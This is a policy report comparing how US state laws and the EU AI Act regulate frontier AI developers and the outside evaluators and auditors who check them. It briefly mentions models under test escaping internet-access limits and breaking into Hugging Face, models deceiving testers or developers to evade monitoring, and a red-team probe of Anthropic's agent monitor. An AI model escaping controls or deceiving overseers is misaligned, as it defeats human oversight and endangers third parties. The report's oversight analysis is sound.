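# Regulating AI developers or regulating those who evaluate and audit them: leverage, independence and accountability

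## The parties and the ways of controlling them

Governments can limit harm from AI models by regulating the companies that build them, or the outside people and firms that examine those models and companies. US states enacted both kinds of rule in 2026. In July Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires the largest developers of advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. In September California enacted SB 813, which lets private bodies apply for state recognition as expert and independent assessors of AI but does not require anyone to use them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) survey eight such laws and bills in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They call bodies like those recognised in California independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

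Calls for outside checks grew over the summer of 2026 after a series of incidents involving AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. In the best-known case, models being tested at OpenAI got past limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The dispute over whom to regulate concerns leverage, independence and accountability. Leverage is how much a rule for one party changes the risk to the public. Independence is an assessor's freedom to choose its tests, reach its conclusion and publish it without fear of losing money or access. Accountability means having to answer to someone who can demand an explanation and impose a consequence.

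### What each party does

A developer designs, trains and releases an AI model. A frontier developer builds the most capable general-purpose models, and statutes identify these companies by the computing power they use or the revenue they earn. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a performance test, which counts a model as frontier if it trails the best by no more than a year on a broad set of benchmarks. Its definition excludes companies that only build products on someone else's model.

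An evaluator tests what a model can do or how it behaves, usually by giving it questions or tasks and studying its responses. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can break into a protected network or whether it lies about a mistake. An auditor checks a developer's practices or systems against a stated standard and issues a signed conclusion.

An auditor, unlike an evaluator, has to compare the developer's conduct with a standard, such as a statute or the company's own published policy. An evaluator can simply report that a model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks. In Illinois the auditor will check compliance with the statute, so a developer could in principle pass its audit with a model that evaluators find alarming.

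Evaluation and auditing overlap, since an auditor may run or commission evaluations as part of the evidence. But an audit also needs a pass mark, without which an audit of a model's safety is only a signed evaluation. AI often has no pass mark, and in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) ask whether a system passes at 50%, 80% or 81% of some expectation about harm.

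Assessors also differ in how far they look beyond the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden goals, sets out five kinds of audit in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*. They cover the AI system itself, its training design, its release plan, the security around it and the governance of the institutions involved. Brundage and colleagues argue for examining the whole company, because a model can cause harm inside the company before any customer uses it.

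One engagement from March 2026 supports them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sent one staff member to attack part of the system that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In three weeks the work revealed several previously unknown weaknesses, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). An evaluator who could only send questions to the model from outside would have been unlikely to find them.

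"External assessor" here means an evaluator or auditor outside the developer who works by agreement with it or under a legal power. Independent researchers have no such agreement or power. They study systems already in use and usually see only what a customer sees, but they can still find important problems. The US standards agency NIST tested facial recognition software for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits an outside project, the Algorithmic Justice League's Gender Shades audit, with exposing the gap.

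### First, second and third parties

Raji and colleagues describe a convention that classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the company under examination. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract examines them, as when a city buys software and checks it for bias. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body is engaged to examine them.

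Other authors use the same words differently. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, count any auditor under contract with the developer as a second party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses a separate term, "external", for an auditor the company hires. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), even a different team inside the same company counts as a second party.

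| Who does the checking | Raji and colleagues | Hartmann and colleagues | *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | First party | First party | Internal |
| An outside firm that the developer hires | Third party | Second party | External |
| A regulator | Third party | Third party | Third party |
| A journalist or non-profit with no contract | Not conventionally an audit | Third party | Third party |

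The labels conflict in the second row. The Illinois statute tells a developer to "retain a third party", but while Raji and colleagues would call the firm it hires a third party, Hartmann and colleagues would call it a second party. A politician who promises "third-party audits" may therefore mean audits by an inspector the developer cannot refuse or by a consultant the developer picks. Raji and colleagues advise readers to look past the label and check who selects the auditor, who pays, and what happens to the report.

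Different assessors report to different audiences. An internal team reports to its own managers, an independent researcher can publish directly, and a hired assessor falls in between. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, the research company Goodfire, will publish what it discovers, but its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Kalkar and colleagues propose graded access to IVOs' reports. The company and the body that supervises the IVO would get the full report, regulators and courts would get it when someone has to correct a fault, and the public would get a short statement of scope, result and limits.

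### One model from training to release

A developer training a new general-purpose model chooses the data, the computing power and the safeguards, and its own staff test saved copies of the model during training. Outsiders have rarely seen this stage, but some now do as embedded evaluators, who are external evaluators working inside a developer with continuing access to its staff and systems. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's.

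An embedded evaluator who sees a partly trained model deceive its testers can warn the developer but must rely on others to stop the training. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such warnings go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and to a government body if the company's own governance fails.

As release approaches, more evaluators get a nearly finished version, usually through a remote interface, but they have little time to test it. A policy lead at Palisade Research, another evaluator, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio, which tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model and received four. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more business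 days. SecureBio cut the scope of its work, though it could decide which tests to drop.

Suppose the evaluators find that the imaginary model gives real help to someone breaking into a company's network. The developer can train it to refuse such requests, restrict it to vetted customers, postpone the release, or release it anyway and describe the problem in the model's published safety report. The developer makes this choice unless a law requires otherwise. The evaluators may test the corrected version if they get access to it.

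After release, independent researchers can also test the model and publish their findings without the developer's approval. An auditor comes once a year and may sign a clean conclusion, sign one with reservations or decline to sign. A regulator with the legal power can order changes or seek a penalty, and a court can consider the assessors' reports if someone sues.

An assessor usually produces a finding, and the developer or a regulator decides what to do with it. Kalkar and colleagues make this a design principle, calling findings "evidence, not verdicts". In some other industries, one body does both jobs. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, reviews the evidence on a new medicine and also decides whether the company may sell it. In AI the two jobs are mostly separate, so a good finding has no effect if nobody has to respond to it. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of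 AI* (2021) argues that audits build trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has consequences for the developer. Apollo Research, which has an interest in the matter because it is an assessor, also holds that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them.

### The instruments

A government can regulate either developers or assessors by imposing duties, requiring licences or disclosure, assigning liability, or granting or barring access.

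A duty requires someone to act. Illinois requires developers to hire auditors, and a second California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A licence is official permission that the state can refuse or take back. Medicines, for example, need approval before sale, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary, revocable licence for AI assessors.

Liability makes someone answer in court for harm. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 and cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. Lawmakers can also offer reduced liability as a reward. Connecticut's pilot scheme offers companies that pass verification "evidentiary support" in civil cases, and a federal discussion draft of June 2026 would protect licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) from lawsuits, except those over wilful misconduct.

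Disclosure works by making a party's practices public. Illinois requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Some evaluators already publish their working conditions and conflicts of interest, though no statute requires them to.

Outsiders can learn only what their access allows. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain data from very large online platforms, and Hartmann and colleagues object that the EU's AI Act contains no equivalent. Researchers who probe models also risk having developers close their accounts or threaten legal action. Several proposals would protect them with a safe harbour, a promise in law or contract that conduct within set limits will go unpunished.

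A single rule can bind both developers and auditors. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor, which creates demand for auditing, an industry that barely exists. The same statute requires the auditor to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, so anyone who wants the work must meet those conditions, even though the duty to commission it falls on the developer. If a legislature also prohibited developers from releasing a model without the auditor's approval, the auditor would become a gatekeeper, a third party that can stop misconduct by withholding approval or service.

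Illinois and California have each built half of this arrangement. Illinois has created demand for assessors, but Kalkar and colleagues find that its law names no authority to designate who is competent. California has an agency to designate assessors but does not guarantee them customers. The federal FRONTIER AI Act, a bill from July 2026, would combine the two by having IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce assess very large frontier developers every six months.

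### Three hard cases

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models before release. Although they are government bodies, they act as evaluators in these tests, not regulators. They examine the model by agreement with the developer, who still decides whether to release it. Even so, Brundage and colleagues note that companies have fixed safety problems the institutes found.

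The federal discussion draft would give CAISI a new role, licensing the private assessors. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a body with that power should not conduct evaluations itself, because it would then be judging organizations that do the same work it does.

A state institute can take part in a joint test without controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied the joint exercises of an international network of these institutes. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing and analysis. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model.

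The second case is a contractor that builds a test environment, such as a simulated company network, and hands it to the developer's staff. This firm is a supplier, because the developer carries out the evaluation and draws the conclusions. If the firm runs the model in that network and reports the result, it becomes an evaluator.

Goodfire is a borderline case, because it will help OpenAI debug models during training and will also publish findings about them. The classification matters because a badly built environment can let a model reach real computers, and a rule that names only evaluators and auditors would not cover the firm that built it.

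The third case is an academic who uses free credits from a developer to study its model. The academic is still an independent researcher if the developer has no say over the research question or the publication, but becomes an external assessor working by agreement if the terms give the developer approval over the project or the paper.

AI companies can have leverage over evaluators even when they give them free access and credits. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls for its term, but say the evaluator only partly controls provider credits, because the provider can withdraw them. METR takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products and access to unreleased models, and it has disclosed that these benefits "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". An academic with a smaller budget and no other source of computing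 power has more reason to stay on good terms with these companies.

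## Duties the law places on developers

Three US states and the European Union have enacted rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois phases in SB 315 over 2027 and 2028. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

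All four laws make developers disclose information. The state laws also penalise a large developer that breaks its own published safety policy, and Illinois adds a compulsory audit. Only the EU law gives a government an express power to demand changes to a model or its removal from the market.

### Which companies the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later training such as fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety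 Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same computing and revenue thresholds.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three statutes a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states and everywhere else. The second description fits better for frontier developers, since the statutes' definitions match almost word for word and the main differences are in deadlines, penalties and the Illinois audit.

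The AI Act places duties on "providers". According to the European Commission, a provider is anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market, even if the model is free or the provider is outside the EU. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' figure, and it applies no revenue test.

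| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500m in revenue | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual compliance audit | Commission may evaluate; voluntary code adds outside evaluators |
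| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general; the state emergency agency | European Commission |
| Maximum main penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Express power to withdraw a model | No | No | No | Yes |

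### Duties to disclose

Each of the state laws requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report has to include little more than the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer also has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it can meet that last requirement by stating that it used none.

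The states define "catastrophic" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes a biased hiring tool, even if it harms many applicants.

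Some disclosures go only to the state. Large developers in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule, whereas in New York the regulator has to agree to it. All three states exempt these summaries from public-records requests.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. In all three states, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

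The law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, if it injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, says lawmakers had limited some incident categories to cases of actual harm to address opponents' concerns.

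None of these duties requires a developer to change its model. A company may publish an alarming test result on the day it releases the model, because the report can appear "concurrently" with the model. Publication may still lead customers or lawmakers to demand changes. Upfront disclosure is meant to prevent concealment, and the committee gives the example of the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

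SB 53 does not require anyone to check a transparency report. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and relies on insiders to reveal violations. A developer may not punish employees responsible for handling critical safety risks if they reasonably report a violation, or a serious danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report.

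California lawmakers removed contractors from the state's whistleblower protections, and New York's final law omits such protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois's protections for employees are similar to California's.

### Duties to follow a published framework

Each state also requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the use of third parties to assess risk. Such commitments were once voluntary, but a developer that breaks its own framework now faces a penalty.

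This duty can lead a developer to change a model. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model able to help build a biological weapon until a filter reliably blocks such requests. If the company releases the model without the filter, the attorney general can seek a penalty. But if the company had promised only to "consider" a filter, the same release would be lawful. The committee says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

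A developer can also change its promises without anyone's permission. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, though the wording appears to let it publish after making the change. Because the law punishes developers for breaking promises but not for promising little, their lawyers have some reason to advise making fewer promises.

New York requires slightly more than California. Its developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California's must describe how they "approach" it. New York also creates an office, funded by the large developers, that can write rules to implement the Act. The office may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, but the Act mentions no power to set a safety standard that a model must meet.

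The AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test the model, including with adversarial attacks, and to assess and mitigate the risks it finds. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties do not depend on the developer's own promises, so a provider whose published policy is unambitious must still mitigate risks, though the Act leaves open how much mitigation is enough.

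### Duties to submit to an outside check

California twice considered compulsory audits. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor and created a state board to set auditing standards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An early version of Wiener's later bill, SB 53, would have required independent audits from 2030.

Lawmakers removed that requirement before passage "to address opposition concerns", in the committee's words. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Anthropic supported it.

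The three academics who had led Governor Newsom's expert group on frontier AI praised SB 53 when he signed it for moving toward a policy of "trust but verify" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The bill had already lost its main means of verification. SB 813, the state's later law on recognising assessors, does not require developers to use one.

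New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The law firm Davis Polk describes the amendments as bringing the act closer to California's law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) treat the amended text as final in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState notes that this text does not require a third-party audit, although earlier drafts did.

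Illinois then enacted the audit requirement that the other two states had dropped. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. The annual audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but to protect its secrets it may restrict note-taking and copying or make the auditor read documents on its premises.

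The law covered in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, a 2026 Washington Examiner report, requires an audit of the company's compliance with its framework and transparency duties, and an assessment of its internal controls. The auditor must judge whether the company "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The law does not require the auditor to test the model or decide whether its risks are acceptable, so the Examiner report could give readers the wrong idea of what the auditor examines.

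The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state emergency agency. These officials can ask for access to the report, but under the statute this access is also "with redactions". An official may therefore have to decide whether to sue without seeing the passages the developer considers most sensitive.

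An unfavourable audit does not stop a release. A developer faces a penalty if it fails to commission the audit, and it may face another if the auditor finds that the developer broke its framework and the attorney general brings a case. The audit can thus make the developer's existing promise easier to enforce, but it adds no safety requirement for the model.

Independent experts drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while other companies must still comply and show it in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

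The code's safety chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant danger, experience testing models and adequate information security. Unlike an Illinois auditor, they must examine the model itself.

The code lets signatories go without outside evaluators in two main cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that meets the code's conditions for a safe reference. The second is when the signatory searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the signatory must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

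Both exceptions depend at first on the developer's own judgement. The second could matter a lot while few organisations have the necessary skills. It also gives a developer less reason to help new evaluators get started, though the Commission can question a company that claims it found no evaluator.

### Powers to restrict or withdraw a model

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it does so through its AI Office, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. Officials can begin by demanding documents and information from a provider under *Article 91* of the Act (European Commission edition), sometimes after a "structured dialogue" with the company.

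If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if officials suspect a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 and require access to it. Under recital 164 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the AI Office should be able to have independent experts carry out these evaluations on its behalf. The experts would work for the regulator, unlike the evaluators a developer engages under the code.

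Under *Article 93* (same European Commission edition), the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its basic obligations, to mitigate a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers during a structured dialogue to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. Although Article 93 uses the word "requests", a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

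This is the most direct control over a model in any of the four laws, because a public authority can demand a specific change after release, whatever the developer's framework says. But the Act does not require the Commission to approve a general-purpose model before release, so unless the provider holds it back, people may already be using the model when the Commission acts. Recall is also harder if the provider has published the weights, since others will have copies.

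In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, offices and contact people. The requirement resembles a licence, but neither statute lists a dangerous model as a reason for rejecting a statement. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year.

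SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required them to be able to shut a model down, and let the attorney general ask for a court order. SB 53 kept none of these provisions, so it gives California less power than SB 1047 would have. A court might still stop a company under another law, since SB 53 leaves other legal duties and remedies in place.

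### Penalties, enforcement and the White House accord

The penalties differ greatly in size. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. For a developer with $20 billion, it is 0.005%, while the EU's 3% would be $600 million. A company might commit several violations, and bad publicity could also harm it, but a state penalty alone would rarely outweigh the profit from releasing a leading model on time.

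The main state penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer in California must report incidents and must not mislead the public, but SB 53's penalty clause does not cover it. The developer's employees can still sue over retaliation.

There is almost no enforcement record to judge these laws by. New York and Illinois have nothing to enforce before January 2027, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026. In California, only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties. His lawsuit against OpenAI is too recent to show how courts will interpret a developer's safety duties.

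The federal government, meanwhile, has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

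On paper, the accord goes further than California and New York law because it includes an outside auditor, but it is not legally enforceable. State law could still apply if a large developer falsely claimed to be keeping the accord's safety commitments. That claim might count as a misleading statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, which all three states prohibit.

### Objections to rules based on size

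Critics say that rules written for today's largest companies will not cover dangerous models built by others. Newsom made this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" and that a law aimed only at the most expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security.

Technical progress strengthens his point. As training becomes more efficient, a developer needs less computing power to reach a given capability, so a fixed threshold covers a shrinking share of the models that can do harm. The revenue test leaves another gap, because a start-up could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it had $500 million in sales, and would then owe only the lighter duties.

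A second criticism is that regulation can entrench the companies it targets. A firm with thousands of employees can pay for lawyers, auditors and quarterly summaries more easily than a new rival can. Large firms may also help shape the standards that later entrants have to meet.

Defenders of the laws reply that the thresholds are meant to prevent this by placing the heaviest costs on companies that can afford them, while smaller competitors owe a short report or nothing. California's legislature accepted that smaller developers might one day pose a catastrophic risk and wrote into SB 53 that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The state's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the definitions every year, and it may propose tests based on what a model can do.

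This reply works better against the charge of entrenchment than against the charge of missing dangerous models. Raising California's revenue threshold to $500 million exempted more small companies from the heavier duties, which means those duties cover fewer developers. The Department of Technology can only advise on changing which developers the law covers. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general make such changes, but lawmakers removed that power, so a change now needs a new statute.

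The EU has more room to adapt. Besides computing power, the Commission can consider a model's capabilities, the size of its dataset and the number of its users, and a scientific panel can alert it to a dangerous model below the threshold. This lets the EU cover a small developer with an unusually capable model, but makes it harder for such a company to know in advance which duties it will owe.

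## Duties the law places on evaluators and auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that made California the first US state to regulate who may audit AI, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). AB 1405 creates a mandatory registry of auditors, and SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above it for independent verification organizations (IVOs).

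Neither law requires a developer to hire an assessor, and both place their duties mainly on auditors who check a company's controls. An evaluator that only tests what a model can do usually has no duties under either law unless it applies to become an IVO.

The European Union has stricter rules for auditors of very large online platforms and for bodies that certify certain high-risk products, but it does not license the firms that test frontier models.

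### How an assessor becomes an IVO

SB 813 puts the Government Operations Agency in charge of IVOs. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to decide by January 1, 2028, what applicants must submit, how it will choose among them and how it will suspend or end a designation.

An applicant must set out its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant can assess risk and explain its method, employs people with enough technical skill, manages conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses. The statute requires the agency to "consider" these points but does not make each one a condition of entry, so entry depends heavily on the criteria the agency writes.

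The rule on payment is firmer. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but it may not accept terms that make payment, or its amount, depend on the result. An IVO that hopes for repeat business could still have a reason to please its client.

The agency's procedures for suspending an IVO must take account of six kinds of failure:

- departing from appropriate standards;
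- material misrepresentations in an application, audit report or required disclosure;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

The last item is less common in rules for auditors, but it makes sense here because an assessor with deep access to a frontier model is a good target for anyone who wants to steal the model or its developer's secrets.

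Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers its standards and methods, changes to the information in its application, and any changes in governance or funding that bear on its independence. It does not have to include findings about any model, so legislators may not learn from these reports whether a model failed an assessment. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it must describe what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

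The agency must also set up working groups to help identify standards and write the criteria. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems better than most outsiders do, but including them lets the industry help set the rules for its own inspectors.

SB 813 does not make clear whether an evaluator that never audits compliance can become an IVO. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, which concern compliance with state law. Yet under a later clause, an IVO does not have to conduct compliance audits to register. This suggests that lawmakers wanted to admit organisations that only assess risk, but the agency will have to decide.

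A developer gets little in return for hiring an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system against a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq presents this as a way for companies to reduce their liability, but it could also work against them if a plaintiff points to an audit that found a fault the developer then ignored.

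### What registered auditors must do

AB 1405 requires the same agency to open an AI Auditor Registry by January 1, 2029. From that date nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit without registering. Both laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has put in place for an AI model and needs in order to comply with state law.

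To register, an auditor must pay an annual fee and file information that the agency publishes. Under the final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must provide contact details, any certifications, a list of the California laws under which it works and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. It must also file a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards the auditor applies and gives the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate.

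The law requires no exam or minimum experience to register, and it gives the agency no express ground for rejecting an applicant whose methods are weak. Customers can therefore learn from the registration who an auditor is and how it claims to work, but they have to judge for themselves whether the work is any good. The law does let the agency adopt further professional standards later, including standards of competence.

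A registered auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Its report must give the scope of the audit, the results and the evidence for them, and, where appropriate, a remedy for each deficiency. The report must also describe whether the client followed its own safety protocols, where these fall within the audit's scope, and any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had, such as a client's refusal to hand over its security logs.

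But the auditor only has to give that report to the client. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, though the auditor must keep it and the supporting documents for at least ten years.

The conflict-of-interest rules are more detailed than anything in SB 813. An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a tie. An auditor also may not audit its own work, so a consultancy that designed a developer's incident-reporting system could not later audit that system.

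AB 1405 also protects the auditor's staff. An auditor may not stop an employee from telling the attorney general, the labor commissioner or the agency that the auditor is violating the law's requirements, and may not punish an employee who does. The protection covers only reports about the auditor, so an employee who finds that the client is hiding a dangerous model would need protection under another law. California's whistleblower rules for frontier developers do not cover contractors.

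Members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, and it may remove an auditor from the registry for a violation and refer the auditor to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

AB 1405 sets no fine of its own. Its enforcement clause covers only registered auditors, even though the law's main prohibition applies to people who have not registered. The state would probably have to pursue an unregistered auditor under a more general law, such as its law on unfair business practices.

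A licensed accountant or accounting firm must still register under AB 1405, but it automatically satisfies the requirements on independence and the contents of reports if it follows its profession's own rules. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. This avoids giving accountants two overlapping sets of rules, but it leaves a board with long experience of financial audits to judge complaints about AI audits, which require quite different technical knowledge.

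Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. He said it would bring forward oversight of AI auditors "by a full year", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and "kill-switch" framework*. The agency can finish its work early, since the dates for the IVO criteria and the registry are only deadlines. But the ban on unregistered auditors starts on January 1, 2029 by statute, which a governor cannot amend by order.

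The order also asked experts to recommend further changes by November 16, 2026, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). One proposal would require frontier companies to have an IVO working inside their labs, which would guarantee IVOs customers, as SB 813 does not, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

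### What lawmakers removed

Early versions of AB 1405 did more to limit movement between auditors and the companies they audit. By July 2025 the bill barred an auditor from accepting employment with a client within 12 months of completing an audit, and from auditing any company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes both rules as a way "to prevent possible collusion".

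Lawmakers dropped the first rule. The final law instead forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client only "while participating in the audit", so an auditor could apply to the client days after signing a favourable report.

The second rule remains in a narrower form. An auditing firm may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, the client employed that person in a role with material responsibility for, or material participation in, the subject of the audit. A former safety manager could not audit a safety process she ran within the past year, but a former salesman at the same company could join the team unless his old job created another conflict.

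Two other rules disappeared. One prohibited auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations in their reports. The other let them reveal information about a client only in listed cases, such as answering a subpoena or an official inquiry. Without the second rule, confidentiality depends largely on the contract between auditor and client. An auditor may end up with more or less freedom to speak than the old rule allowed, based on its bargaining power.

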